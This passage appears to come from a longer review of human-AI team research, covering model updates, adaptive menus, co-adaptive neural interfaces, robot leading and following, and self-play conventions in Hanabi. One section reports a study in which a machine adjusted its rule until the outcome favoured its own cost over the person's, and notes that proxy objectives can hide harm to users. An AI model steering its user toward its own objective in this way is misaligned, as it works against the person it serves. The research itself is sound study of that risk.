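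Solomon and colleagues think that participants often assumed an update was an improvement. But participants may also have reasonably concluded this from what they saw. In a comparison group that received every update automatically, 74% of updates improved the agent on the board people had corrected, but only 65% improved it across all the boards. A participant who watched only the corrected board could see that the new version did better there, but not that it did worse on others. When another group watched the two versions on a board where their scores differed most, 73% of its choices about harmful updates were correct.

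All this matters much less when people can check the advice quickly. Someone who gets a solution to an equation from a program can put it back into the equation to see whether it works, without knowing what kinds of equation the program gets wrong. If Marvin's workers had been able to check each recommendation for free, they would have earned 3.2 cents per object before the update and 3.4 after it, wherever the new errors fell. A mental model also matters little if the system's errors are too irregular to learn. The user then has nothing to unlearn, and if she accepts all the advice, the team gains whatever accuracy the system gains.

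Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023), in *What Lies Beneath?*, studied an update in a task where people could check the results by eye. Their 252 participants looked for other photographs of people in American Civil War portraits. A face-recognition model returned a ranked list of candidates, which participants could compare with the portrait side by side. Each of eight searches randomly used either a 2017 model or a much better 2021 one, and participants weren't told which. In the researchers' own tests, the new model found 76% of the true matches and the old one found 54%. The new model also returned fewer candidates per search, about 20 on average compared with 378.

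Participants were right about whether the model had changed since the last search 49% of the time, which is no better than guessing. They still did slightly better with the new model, identifying 63% of the true matches in their results, up from 56%, and taking about 17 seconds less on each search. About 81% of their identifications were correct with either model. Mohanty and colleagues call the gain minimal, but their measure leaves out part of it because it doesn't count true matches that the old model never returned as missed. Multiplying the share of true matches each model returned by the share of those that participants identified suggests, very roughly, that people would find 30% of all true matches with the old model (0.54 × 0.56) and 48% with the new one (0.76 × 0.63).

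This result is compatible with the one from the game, because the models alternated at random over only eight searches, which gave participants little chance to form a mental model of the old one that the new one could violate. In a second study, Mohanty and colleagues asked ten regular users of a photo-identification website, who already knew the old model, to keep a two-week diary while trying both. They preferred the new model for 54 photographs, the old one for 27, and both together for 19. One user came across what looks like a negative flip, a face that the old model had ranked second but that "didn't even show up in the New Model." Because the website had kept the old model available, the user could still find the photograph by switching back.

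## Are interfaces that rearrange themselves harder to use?

The updates described so far replaced a whole system at once. An adaptive menu changes in much smaller steps, for one person, and sometimes after every click. Researchers have run controlled tests of such menus since the 1980s. Menus are simple enough that researchers could measure how many seconds a user saves when a prediction is right and how many she loses when items move.

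Microsoft added adaptive menus to Office 2000. Each menu opened as a short list of commands, and the user had to wait a few seconds or click an arrow to see the rest. If she picked one of the hidden commands, it joined the short list the next time she opened the menu, and it dropped out again if she stopped using it.

Most adaptive menus predict the next command from how often and how recently the user has chosen each command. They put the most likely commands at the top of a menu or on a toolbar. If the prediction is right, the user reads less and moves the mouse a shorter distance. But this also moves other commands. A user who has learned that "Print" is fifth from the top will go straight there and may find a different command.

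### Searching and remembering

Cockburn, Gutwin and Greenberg (2007), in *A Predictive Model of Menu Performance*, modelled this loss by separating the time it takes to find an item from the time it takes to point at it. Someone who doesn't know where an item is has to search, which takes time that grows linearly with the number of items, n. Someone who does know only has to choose between places she remembers, and that time grows with the logarithm of n:

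search time = a + b × n

decision time = c + d × log₂(n)

The constants a, b, c and d have to come from measuring real users. Most users are somewhere between novice and expert. One way to describe them is with a number e, which is 0 for a complete novice and 1 for an expert:

finding time = (1 − e) × search time + e × decision time

Practice raises e, and moving the items lowers it.

Suppose, for illustration, that a and c are 0.3 seconds and b and d are 0.1. In a menu of 16 items, a novice needs 0.3 + 1.6 = 1.9 seconds to find an item, while an expert needs 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. If the menu stays the same, the user's time gradually falls from 1.9 seconds to 0.7. If it reshuffles before every selection, her time stays at 1.9 seconds however long she uses it. With 32 items, the times would be 3.5 and 0.8 seconds, so an expert loses more time to a reshuffle when the menu is longer.

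The model also implies that rearranging a menu does very little harm if nobody has learned it. This may explain why an adaptive menu for looking up names in a telephone directory was faster than a fixed one when Greenberg and Witten tested it in 1985. Gajos, Czerwinski and colleagues point out in *Exploring the Design Space for Adaptive Graphical User Interfaces* (2006) that the directory had over a thousand entries, too many for users to remember where each one was. They had to search either way, and the adaptive menu gave them a shorter path to the names they looked up most.

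### Menus that move their items

The next well-known experiment found the opposite. In *Dynamic versus static menus* (Mitchell and Shneiderman, 1989), 63 people each completed two sets of 12 tasks, one with a fixed menu and one with a menu that kept the most frequently chosen items at the top. In the first set, people using the changing menu were significantly slower than people using the fixed one, but in the second set the type of menu made no difference to speed. Of the participants, 81% preferred the fixed menu.

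This is weaker evidence against adaptation than it looks. According to Gajos and colleagues' review, the fixed menu was in alphabetical order, which helps people who know a command's name find it even if they have never seen the menu before. So part of the difference may have come from losing alphabetical order, which would also happen with a fixed menu in any other order.

Findlater and McGrenere, in *A Comparison of Static, Adaptive, and Adaptable Menus* (2004), avoided that problem. They gave 27 students three versions of a split menu, which has four items above a dividing line and the rest below. In the static version, the top four never changed. In the user-adjusted version, students chose the top four by clicking arrows. In the self-adjusting version, an algorithm reserved two of the top places for frequently used items and two for recently used ones. When a student picked an item from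 below the line, the algorithm moved it to the top. It then moved down either the oldest of the recent items or the least used of the frequent ones, whichever the student had used less.

The students made 200 selections taken from a record of an office assistant using Microsoft Word. Findlater and McGrenere replaced the command names with other words, such as the names of cities and drinks, so that knowing Word wouldn't help. Students went through the same 200 selections twice with each menu. They could change the user-adjusted menu only between the two passes.

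| Menu | First pass (seconds) | Second pass (seconds) | Students who liked it best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 327 | 307 | 4 |
| Self-adjusting | 354 | 332 | 8 |
| User-adjusted | 411 | 319 | 15 |

On the second pass, the static menu was significantly faster than the self-adjusting one, regardless of the order in which students tried them. The difference was 25 seconds over 200 selections, or about an eighth of a second each. Six students said the self-adjusting menu was frustrating because it was inconsistent. Even so, twice as many students picked it as their favorite as picked the static menu, which was the fastest.

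The static menu had an advantage that no real menu has. Findlater and McGrenere knew the sequence of selections in advance, so its top four items were the ones students would use most. Any change the algorithm made was a move away from that ideal set, so the algorithm had little room to improve on it. The fairer comparison is with the user-adjusted menu on the first pass, when it worked like an ordinary Word menu because nobody had put anything at the top yet. The self-adjusting menu took 14% less time than that. But it also started with the ideal four items, so the experiment can't show how well the algorithm would have done starting from nothing.

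The 22 students who sensibly customised their own menus took 301 seconds on the second pass, about the same as with the static menu and 26 seconds less than with the self-adjusting one. They could predict where things were because they had put them there. But customising took 142 seconds on average. At 26 seconds saved per 200 selections, a user would need about 1,100 selections to recover that time, or roughly six months of work at the office assistant's rate.

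How often a menu changes also seems to matter. Sears and Shneiderman had found ten years earlier that split menus improved both speed and satisfaction, but their menus changed at most once per session, while Findlater and McGrenere's could change after every selection. Gajos and colleagues suspect that this difference explains why the two studies disagree, since users can't learn positions that change faster than they can practise them.

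### Copying a command instead of moving it

A designer can avoid most of this difficulty by copying the predicted command to a separate area and leaving the original where it was. In the 16-item menu above, moving the twelfth item to the top pushes the first eleven down by one place, so twelve items are no longer where the user learned to find them. Copying the item moves none of them. If the prediction is wrong, the user has wasted a glance at the separate area, which she can also choose to ignore.

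Gajos and colleagues tested two adaptive designs in a modified version of Word. One copied predicted buttons to an extra toolbar, while the other moved them from pop-up menus to the main toolbar, which shifted the buttons already there. In the first experiment, 26 people completed flowcharts, edited tables and made posters. Of the two designs, they rated only the copying one significantly higher than an interface that didn't adapt, and they preferred it in a final ranking of all the interfaces. Several complained of feeling disoriented when the moving design removed buttons from the pop-up menus.

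These tasks varied too much for small differences in speed to show. In a second experiment, eight people followed instructions specifying which button to press each time. They were significantly faster when the interface copied buttons than when it didn't adapt. They were also faster when it moved buttons, but that difference fell just short of statistical significance, and the two adaptive designs did not differ significantly. Eight people are too few to settle which design is faster. Still, the moving design should have been faster mechanically, because it promoted only hard-to-reach buttons and so saved more trips into the pop-up menus. It wasn't, which suggests that moving the buttons also slowed people down, offsetting some of the time saved.

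Copying buttons to a separate toolbar takes up screen space, and users have to look in two places. Some participants preferred the moving design because promoted buttons appeared near their old positions, where participants would notice them without checking the toolbar.

### Is it better to be accurate or predictable?

A designer who copies commands still has to choose how to predict which ones the user will need. A simple rule, such as showing the last eight buttons used, is easy to understand. A machine-learning model might predict better but leave the user with no idea why a button has appeared. If Endsley's claim holds in its simple form, the less predictable toolbar should be harder to use.

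Gajos, Everitt and colleagues, in *Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces* (2008), compared the effects of predictability and accuracy in a toolbar that changed its contents. They expected predictability to have more effect than accuracy on people's satisfaction and use of the toolbar. Twenty-three experienced computer users found and clicked a series of buttons in Word. Each button was inside a pop-up menu, and sometimes a copy also appeared on an extra toolbar that held eight buttons. In the predictable conditions, the toolbar showed the eight most recently used buttons. In the unpredictable conditions, its contents changed at random, to represent the worst case of an algorithm nobody could follow. The researchers fixed the sequences in advance so that the toolbar contained the right button either 50% or 70% of the time. Every participant tried all four combinations of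 predictability and accuracy.

| Toolbar | Time for the task (seconds) | Used the toolbar when it had the right button |
|---|---|---|
| Random, 50% accurate | 196 | 69% |
| Predictable, 50% accurate | 199 | 73% |
| Random, 70% accurate | 176 | 89% |
| Predictable, 70% accurate | 177 | 84% |

Raising accuracy from 50% to 70% cut the time by about 10% and made people use the toolbar more. Predictability had no significant effect on either. When Gajos and colleagues compared the predictable toolbar at 50% with the random one at 70%, people were significantly faster with the random one, used it more, and rated it more useful and less frustrating.

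People felt more in control with the predictable toolbar and said they had a better idea of when it would have what they needed. Accuracy also made them feel more in control, but Gajos and colleagues warn that a gain in either accuracy or predictability can't fully make up for a loss in the other.

Why didn't predictability save any time? A rough calculation suggests that it could have. Suppose that finding a button through the pop-up menus takes 3 seconds, clicking it on the toolbar takes 1.7, and checking the toolbar in vain wastes 1 second. A user who always checks the toolbar first takes

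50% accurate: 0.5 × 1.7 + 0.5 × (1 + 3) = 2.85 seconds

70% accurate: 0.7 × 1.7 + 0.3 × (1 + 3) = 2.39 seconds

If she could always predict whether the button would be there, she would never check in vain. She would then average 0.5 × 1.7 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.35 seconds with the 50% toolbar, slightly less than with the random 70% one. Perfect prediction would therefore save her about as much time as the extra 20 points of accuracy.

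Participants were far from perfect at predicting what the toolbar would contain. Most could describe the rule correctly afterwards, but using it required keeping track of the last eight buttons they had clicked. When asked whether they knew when the toolbar would have what they needed, they gave the predictable versions an average of 3.7 out of 7 and the random ones 2.3. Eye-tracking of 16 participants also suggests that their predictions were limited. When they looked at the toolbar first, they failed to find the button 41% of the time if it was random and 34% if it was predictable. That difference saves two or three wasted looks per task, or perhaps two or three seconds out of about three minutes. An experiment with 23 people could easily miss an effect that small.

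The study shows that people can understand a system's rule and still get little help from it in predicting what the system will do, which doesn't mean that being able to predict a system is worthless. A designer who gave up 20 points of accuracy for a rule that users could explain would have slowed them down.

The result is still a counterexample to the simple claim, since a random toolbar is about as hard to understand as a toolbar can be, and people did better with it when it was more accurate. But the design made mistakes unusually easy to recover from, because users could see at a glance whether the button was there, and the original was always in its usual place. In Bansal and colleagues' game, by contrast, workers couldn't see that a recommendation was wrong until they had accepted it and taken the penalty. The extra toolbar also didn't change the menus, so what users already knew about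 them still held. The experiment therefore tested the effect of an algorithm that users can't follow, without the loss of learned positions that made Findlater and McGrenere's self-adjusting menu slower.

### When is a change worth making?

An interface that has to move things can first consider how much relearning each change would require. *A Probabilistic Mental Model for Estimating Disruption* describes a system that estimates how well a user knows a menu, allowing for learning, forgetting and disruption. The system then compares the long-term benefit of a change with the harm of disrupting that knowledge. In the paper's experiments, disruption significantly increased people's search times, and the size of the increase depended on how strong their mental model was.

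The comparison depends on how far ahead the system plans. Suppose that moving a command adds 3 seconds of searching in total, then saves the user 0.1 seconds per use. She breaks even after 30 uses and is 7 seconds ahead after 100. A system that plans only ten uses ahead would never move the command. A system that simply follows recent use might move it, then move it again after ten uses, so that she repeatedly loses time searching and never makes it up.

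Todi, Bailly and colleagues (2021), in *Adapting User Interfaces with Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, built a system that plans several changes ahead. At the end of each session, it simulates many possible sequences of changes to a menu. Models of how people search menus estimate the benefit of each change, including the time lost to relearning. The system adds these up as

total value = r₀ + γ × r₁ + γ² × r₂ + …

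where each r is the estimated benefit at one step, which can be negative, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later steps less weight. It then makes the first change in the best sequence, or no change if none looks worthwhile. In a test with users, this approach did better than both a menu that never changed and one that adapted to how often people used each item.

A system that adapts more intelligently can disturb its user less, because it also gets better at leaving the interface alone. But this depends on a good estimate of what the user has learned, which Todi and colleagues note the system can't observe directly. The user's skills and interests also keep changing as she works, and a change to the interface that would help a beginner could badly disrupt an experienced user.

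## What happens when person and system adapt to each other?

An adaptive menu and its user adjust to each other at the same time, which engineers call co-adaptation. They have studied it closely in neural interfaces, which turn signals from a person's brain or muscles into movements of a cursor or an artificial limb. The decoder, the part that translates the signals, can retrain itself on the user's signals while she is still learning which signals move the cursor where. As a result, neither her mental model of the decoder nor the decoder's fit to her signals has a fixed target.

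### Two learners and one error

A small model shows how this can go wrong. It is an illustration and doesn't describe any real interface. Suppose a cursor is 10 cm to the left of its target. At each step, the person corrects a share a of the error and the machine corrects a share b, each as if the other were going to do nothing. Then

next error = (1 − a − b) × current error

If a = 0.6, the person alone leaves 4 cm of the 10 cm error after one step. A machine with b = 1 alone removes the whole error in one step. Together they move the cursor 6 + 10 = 16 cm, which puts it 6 cm to the right of the target. The next step leaves it 3.6 cm to the left of the target. After three steps the pair is still 2.2 cm off, while the person alone would have been 0.6 cm off.

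| Machine's share b | Error left after one step, machine alone | Error left after one step, with a person who corrects 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 60% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 60%, on the other side |
| 1.5 | 50%, on the other side | 110%, on the other side |

With b = 1.5, the machine overshoots but still settles when it adapts alone. The person also settles alone, but when both adapt together, they swing further from the target at every step. The machine with b = 0.4 is slower alone than the one with b = 1, but it is the best partner of the three because it corrects exactly the error the person leaves.

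For this person, the pair settles faster than she would alone when b is between 0 and 0.8. Between 0.8 and 1.4 it settles more slowly than she would, and at 1.4 or above it never settles. A developer who tuned the machine without a person present would choose b = 1, which would make the pair slower than she is alone.

In this model, a slow machine is best only when the person corrects quickly. The machine's best share is b = 1 − a, so someone who corrects a tenth of the error at a time would do best with a machine that corrects nine-tenths. A machine could also account for its partner's learning. Merel and colleagues, in *A Multi-Agent Control Framework for Co-Adaptation in Brain-Computer Interfaces*, gave a decoder an update rule that does this and found in simulation that it could improve co-adaptation.

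Real people can also stop correcting, which the model doesn't allow. A person who notices that the machine with b = 1.5 overreacts can hold still and let it settle. We would need experiments to find out whether people do anything like this.

### A cursor driven by forearm muscles

In *Modeling and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces*, Madduri (2024) varied how fast a decoder adapted to its users. Fourteen volunteers wore a patch of 64 electrodes on one forearm and tensed their muscles to make a cursor follow a moving target for five minutes at a time. The decoder started with random settings, so volunteers might have no control over the cursor at first. About every 18 seconds, the decoder calculated the best settings for the last 20 seconds of data and moved 25% of the way towards them in the slow version, or 75% in the fast version.

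Volunteers' tracking improved significantly more within a trial when the decoder was slow. Madduri also tried 50% in pilot tests, where only the fastest rate harmed control and the other two didn't differ significantly. This fits the idea that a wide range of rates is useful, up to a limit. *A Framework for Optimizing Co-adaptation in Body-Machine Interfaces* (De Santis, 2021) found something similar in simulations, where a fairly broad range of learning rates for the machine gave a given user the most efficient control, and co-adaptation did better than the user learning alone.

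The fast decoder may also have done worse because of noise. Twenty seconds of muscle activity is a noisy sample, and a decoder that moves most of the way towards each new estimate picks up most of its noise. If the noise is independent from one update to the next, a decoder that moves a share b of the way each time keeps a fraction b/(2 − b) of the noise variance in the long run, which is 14% for the slow decoder and 60% for the fast one. The fast decoder's settings would therefore vary more even if its user never changed. Madduri also mentions random fluctuations in the muscle signal as a possible explanation.

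Madduri estimated each user's "encoder", the rule by which the user turned what they saw on the screen into muscle activity. These estimates changed less over a trial with the fast decoder. Madduri took this as a sign that the decoder may have adapted too fast for users to match.

Waggoner (2026), in *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces*, objects that the estimates can't show how users adapted. The method fits a straight-line relationship between the user's muscle activity and what is on the screen, which the decoder affects. Suppose a user always pushes in proportion to the error up to 5 cm, and no harder beyond that. A line fitted to small errors will be steeper than one fitted to large errors, so if the decoder improves and the errors shrink, the estimate changes even though the user's rule hasn't. Waggoner also argues that a user whose rule does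 change can produce the same estimates as one whose rule doesn't. He suggests adding small random changes to the decoder so that researchers can see how the user responds to each. His objection doesn't apply to the comparison of tracking errors, which shows that the user and decoder together did worse with the fast decoder.

Madduri's own mathematical model connects to the small one above. In it, the user and the decoder each try to reduce the tracking error plus a penalty for their own effort. The cursor's speed depends on the strength of the user's signal multiplied by the decoder's gain. If neither side pays a penalty, then in suitable units an error shrinks at each step by the factor

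1 − 2α_user − 2α_decoder

where each α is a learning rate. This is the small model again, with a = 2α_user and b = 2α_decoder. But nothing then determines how the two sides share the work, because a strong signal with a low gain moves the cursor exactly as a weak signal with a high gain does. The pair can drift from one arrangement to the other without producing any error to correct. Effort penalties stop this drift. In one special case that Madduri works out, they also keep the two learning rates from interfering, so that each side settles as long as its own rate is between 0 and 1.

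When Madduri raised the decoder's penalty in the experiment, the decoder's gain fell and users put in more effort, but their tracking improved by about as much as before. A developer who looked only at tracking error would miss that some of the work had shifted from the decoder to the user. Users also responded differently to the decoder's gain. Some adjusted their effort to keep the cursor at a similar speed, others kept their effort the same and let the speed change, and the rest did some of each.

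In some settings, designers want that. Gillam (2026), in *UW research team applies game theory to create a new framework*, quotes Sam Burden, one of the senior researchers, on using such interfaces in rehabilitation to draw out muscle activity that a patient would struggle to produce when asked.

### When a faster machine is better for the person

Another experiment from the same university found that a faster machine left people better off. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, asked 20 people to make a bar on a screen as short as possible by moving a mouse or a finger. The bar's height depended on the person's movement, h, and on a movement by the machine, m, which the person couldn't see. The machine kept adjusting m to reduce a cost of its own:

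machine's cost = ½m² − hm + h²

For any given h, this is lowest when m = h, so the machine moved towards copying the person. The researchers tried seven speeds of adjustment.

With the slowest machine, pairs ended up near the Nash equilibrium, the point at which neither side can do better by changing only its own movement. With the fastest, they ended up at a point that was better for the person. A made-up formula for the bar shows how this can happen. Suppose

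height = (h + m − 3)² + h²

If the machine barely moves while she adjusts, she finds the best h for the current m, and the two gradually settle at h = m = 1, where the height is 2. If the machine copies her immediately, she discovers by trial that the height is (2h − 3)² + h², which is lowest at h = 1.2, where the height is 1.8. The machine reacts so quickly and consistently that she can treat its reaction as part of how the bar works.

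Speed may have helped here and hurt in Madduri's experiment because different things were changing. The copying machine changed its movement quickly but always followed the same rule, and a person can learn a rule like "it copies me" from experience. Madduri's decoder changed the rule itself every 18 seconds. Endsley's argument about changing systems applies much better to rapid changes in the rule than to rapid changes in movement.

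In Chasnov and colleagues' other two experiments, each with 20 new people, the machine changed its rule between trials. In one, it estimated how the person was responding and used that estimate to choose its best rule. The outcome shifted somewhat in the person's favour, but the change was statistically significant only in the rules, not in the movements. In the other, the machine tried two slightly different rules in successive trials and adjusted its rule in whichever direction reduced its cost. Over repeated rounds, the outcome moved to the point that was best for the machine and worse for the person.

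People in that last experiment responded to each rule about as well as anyone could. In the made-up example, the machine could adopt the rule m = −h, which cancels whatever the person does. The height becomes 9 + h², so her best response is to hold still, which leaves the height at 9, while the machine's cost falls to zero.

Chasnov and colleagues gave the two sides different goals, so these pairs weren't teams in the usual sense. If both sides had shared a goal, steering the person to the machine's best point would have helped her too. But developers often have to train a system on a measurable substitute for what the team wants, such as tracking error alone, which ignores the user's fatigue. When the substitute differs from the team's real goal, a user who adapts smoothly may hide the problem.

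### Leading and following

Even partners with the same goal can get in each other's way if each keeps adjusting to the other. For example, two people who meet in a corridor may step aside in the same direction several times before one of them stands still.

*Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa, 2017) studied this problem with a person and a robot carrying a table through a doorway. They can turn the table either way, but the robot's sensors get a better view of the door if the robot goes through facing forwards, and the person doesn't know this. A robot that always gives way will go along with the worse method when the person prefers it, while one that always insists will get stuck with anyone who won't switch, and may lose that person's trust.

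The robot decides whether to lead or follow by estimating how adaptable the person is. The model treats adaptability as the chance that she switches to the robot's way after they disagree. It assumes she decides whether to switch based on only the last few steps. The robot can't observe her adaptability directly, so it updates its estimate each time they disagree.

Some invented numbers show how the decision works. Suppose the person and the robot have just clashed. If the robot insists once more, the team gains 2 points if she switches and loses 1 point if she doesn't, compared with giving way now. Insisting is worthwhile if the chance that she'll switch is above one in three. Say the robot starts with even odds that she is flexible and switches 80% of the time, or stubborn and switches 10% of the time. The chance of a switch is then 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 45%, so the robot insists. If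 she refuses, the probability that she is flexible falls to

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 18%

and the chance that she'll switch next time falls to about 23%. The robot now gives way and follows her.

In experiments with people, Nikolaidis and colleagues found that a robot using this approach, which sometimes means not adapting to the person, made teams more effective than a robot that only adapted, while keeping the person's trust. The approach depends on the robot being right about which method is better. If it is wrong, it will do most harm to the most adaptable people, because they are the ones who follow it.

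Nikolaidis and colleagues wrote their model of the person by hand. In *NestRL*, Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) instead had an agent practise with partners that adapt, and it learned from this when to lead. They used a version of Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, in which two players must choose the same recipe out of three without talking. Each player supplies one of the two ingredients, so if they choose different recipes they deliver nothing.

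The training has three levels. The first uses simple hand-designed agents that each follow a fixed plan. The researchers train a second set to work with these agents, which teaches it to find out what its partner is making and join in. They then freeze this second set and train the main agent with it. The main agent therefore practises with partners that respond to what it does, but because those partners no longer learn, they can't invent private signals with it. Agents trained together in the ordinary way succeeded every time with their training partners but less than a fifth of the time with unfamiliar ones.

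The agents learned to lead or follow without being programmed to do either. The second-level agents learned to wait, committing to a recipe after their fixed partner in about 86% of episodes. The main agent practised with partners that wait, so it learned to go first, and did so about 80% of the time. Agents from earlier methods had practised only with fixed partners. When paired with partners that adapt, they went first in 23% to 46% of episodes, and the pairs often got stuck.

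In a harder version of the game, where some partners could make only certain recipes, the main agent learned to pick up one ingredient and hold it. A partner that could use the ingredient typically fetched the matching one after 12 steps, compared with 29 steps for a partner that couldn't, so the main agent could learn something about its partner by holding the ingredient and watching. But when the ingredient turned out to be the wrong one, the agent switched in 61% of cases, and only 21% of those episodes succeeded.

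Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues also tested the agent with 25 people, who each played ten episodes with it and ten with PACE, the strongest of the earlier methods. The teams delivered a dish in 79.6% of episodes with the new agent and 52% with PACE. Over the five episodes of a round, deliveries became more frequent with the new agent but stayed flat with PACE. People rated the new agent as more adaptive and felt less time pressure with it.

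The two agents in the human study differed in design as well as training. But in simulation, nested training raised PACE's success with unfamiliar adaptive partners from 56% to 83%, about the same as the new agent's 82%, so the training probably accounts for most of the difference. Nested training also made agents more sophisticated partners, since they learned how others react to them, and people found the resulting agent easier to work with. This is the opposite of what the simple form of Endsley's claim predicts, although with only three recipes, an agent could do little that a person couldn't follow.

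### Choosing a partner to suit the person

A system can also adapt by choosing from a set of ready-made ways of behaving. Li, Ni and colleagues, in *Individualized Mutual Adaptation in Human-Agent Teams*, tried this in a video game in which two spaceships attack a fortress. One player, the bait, draws the fortress's fire, which opens its shield at the back so that the other player, the shooter, can try to destroy the fortress.

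The researchers built 13 bait agents and 11 shooter agents with different styles, had them play together, and recorded how many times per minute each pair destroyed the fortress. When a person plays, the system compares her recent moves with the moves each agent in her role would probably have made. It finds the agent most like her, looks up the partner that did best with that agent, and plays the next one-minute game in that partner's style.

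The researchers first checked whether results from agents playing with each other also held when people played with agents. Each person played with five agents that didn't adapt. The more a person played like an agent's best partner, the better the team did, with a correlation of 0.83 for people playing the shooter and 0.64 for people playing the bait. Squaring these correlations shows that the match accounted for about 70% and 40% of the variation in team scores.

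In the main experiment, people played 15 games with one of three partners. The adaptive partner chose its style as described. The fixed partner kept one randomly chosen style throughout, and the random partner picked a style at random for each game. The researchers treated the first five games as practice.

Among the 42 people who played as shooters, those with the adaptive partner had team scores 42% higher than those with the random partner. They also outscored those with the fixed partner in games 6 to 8, but the fixed-partner teams then caught up, and the difference over all ten games wasn't statistically significant. For the 29 people who played as the bait, the type of partner made no significant difference. The system had little to adapt to in their case, because it classed most of them as the same type and so chose the same style 90% of the time.

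Li and colleagues point out that the fixed partner's advantage over the random one must come from people learning their particular partner, since both groups had equal practice at the game. The random partner disrupted this learning by changing every minute for no reason. The adaptive partner could change too, but its changes suited the person, which seems to have made up for whatever the person had to relearn.

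The researchers also picked the fixed partner's style at random, and some styles were poor, so adaptation looked better than it would have against a well-chosen fixed partner. In the scores they published for seven baits and seven shooters, the average bait destroyed the fortress 4.9 times a minute, and the best all-round bait 5.9 times. Choosing the ideal bait for each shooter would raise this only to about 6.0. These scores come from agents paired with other agents, and people may vary more, but they suggest that a designer could have got most of the benefit by picking one good partner and keeping it fixed.

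These teams rely heavily on people's ability to adapt. In *Understanding the Criticality of Human Adaptation when Designing Human-Centered AI Teammates*, Flathmann and McNeese (2022) ran an experiment with 60 people and concluded that people adapt around their AI teammates even when those teammates change. They argue that designers should make use of this ability as well as building systems that adapt to people. But Li and colleagues' players, who could presumably adapt as well as anyone, still did worse when their partner kept changing.

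### What separates the successes from the failures?

Mutual adaptation works only if enough of what the person has learned survives each change. *Neural Plasticity in Sensorimotor Brain–Machine Interfaces*, a review of brain-controlled devices, reports that completely retraining the decoder every day disrupts users' learning, but that users whose decoder is adjusted occasionally develop signs of skill similar to those seen with a fixed decoder. A small adjustment leaves most of a user's practice valid, but complete retraining may leave very little.

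The safest way to meet this condition would be to keep the system fixed. According to the theory in *Encoder-Decoder Optimization for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, if engineers choose the right fixed decoder, only the user needs to learn for the pair to reach its best performance. But the right decoder may not stay right. *From Neurons to Conversation* (2026), a review of interfaces that turn brain activity into speech, notes that recordings drift and that fatigue, medication and changes of strategy alter users' signals. If the decoder doesn't adjust, performance often declines from one session to the next. Adaptation is therefore most useful when something outside the partnership is changing, and harder to justify when the system is only responding to the user's own learning.

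The same review warns that rapid updates may destabilise a strategy the user has already learned. It also cites a modelling argument that the most accurate decoder on recorded data isn't necessarily the best. A good decoder is one the user can learn and control stably with little effort. Recorded signals don't change in response to a new decoder, so testing on them is like setting a to zero in the small model, where the machine with b = 1 looks best.

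The signal the system adapts to must also keep its meaning once the person starts adapting. In *Pain Control by Co-adaptive Learning in a Brain-Machine Interface*, researchers used activity in one brain region as a measure of pain, which a control system then tried to reduce. When people tried to help, for example by deliberately increasing their brain activity, the region's activity became a worse measure of their pain. Slowing the machine down wouldn't have fixed this, because their own efforts were changing the signal it used.

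The effects of adaptation may also change with longer use. Madduri's volunteers spent 80 minutes controlling the cursor, and Li and colleagues' players spent 15 minutes on their games. Adaptation helped those players most early on, before people had learned to work with a fixed partner. Someone who uses a system for years spends most of that time past this stage.

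## Why can strong training results produce a partner people cannot follow?

A system that never changes can still be hard to work with, because it may never have trained with a person. Many game-playing agents learn by self-play, in which an agent practises with copies of itself. Agents trained this way have beaten human experts at games such as Go and Dota.

In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) suggest that preparing for a perfect opponent works in competitive games because the agent can only gain when a real opponent makes a mistake. In their example, the agent picks a move that should earn it at least 3 points, and gets 7 because its opponent replies badly. In a cooperative game, the same assumption backfires. The agent picks a move that would earn both players 8 points if its partner replied perfectly, but the partner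 replies badly and they get 1 point, the worst result possible.

### A code that only two players know

Cooperation can also fail when neither player makes a mistake. Suppose a prize is in either the left or the right box. One agent, the sender, sees where it is and shows a red or yellow light. The other, the receiver, then opens a box. Red for left and yellow for right works perfectly, and so does the reverse. Agents that practise together start by acting at random. Whichever of these two codes happens to succeed early becomes more frequent, until they always use it and always find the prize. A code like this is a convention, an arbitrary but shared way of acting or signalling that works only if all partners know it.

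Now pair the sender with a receiver from a separate training run. There is a 50% chance that both runs settled on the same code, in which case the new pair always succeeds. Otherwise it always fails. The average success rate is

0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 0% = 50%

The receiver would do just as well ignoring the light and opening a box at random. More training with the old partners can't fix this, because they already score 100% together and would drop to zero if only one of them switched codes. With five boxes and five colours, there are 120 possible codes. Two strangers would agree on one colour in five on average, which is again no better than chance.

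A person who joins as the receiver can learn a two-colour code in one round if she gets to see where the prize was. With five colours, she has to learn four meanings before she can infer the fifth. In a more complicated game, the meaning of a signal can depend on everything that has happened so far, so she has much more to learn and no written guide to learn it from.

Hanabi is a card game that depends on such signals. Players try to build five piles of cards in order, for a maximum of 25 points. Each player sees only the other's hand. A hint can reveal only which of the partner's cards have a certain colour or number, and hints are limited, so experienced players agree on what else a hint implies. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that learned to use "red" or "yellow" hints to mean that the partner's newest card was playable. A person would not immediately understand such a hint.

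Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, collected published scores for two-player games. This is a selection:

| Agent | Type | With a copy of itself | With unfamiliar agents | With people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACHA | Learned | 22.7 | 1.0 | – |
| SAD | Learned | 24.0 | 3.0 | – |
| SAD+AUX | Learned | 24.0 | 21.1 | 9.2 |
| Other-Play | Learned | 24.1 | 22.5 | 15.8 |
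| Intentional AI | Hand-written rules | 12.6 | 13.8 | 15.0 |

Like the sender and receiver above, the first two agents are near perfect with their own copies but almost useless with anyone else. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) reported the same problem in learning agents from independent training runs, which scored only slightly above zero when they played together.

A strong agent doesn't have to be a poor partner for people, since Other-Play scored highest both with a copy of itself and with people. Comparing only SAD+AUX and Intentional AI would support the simple form of Endsley's claim, because SAD+AUX scored almost twice as much as Intentional AI when each played with a copy of itself, but much less when each played with people. These scores come from different studies with different players and decks, so small differences between them mean little.

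### Agents that got in the cook's way

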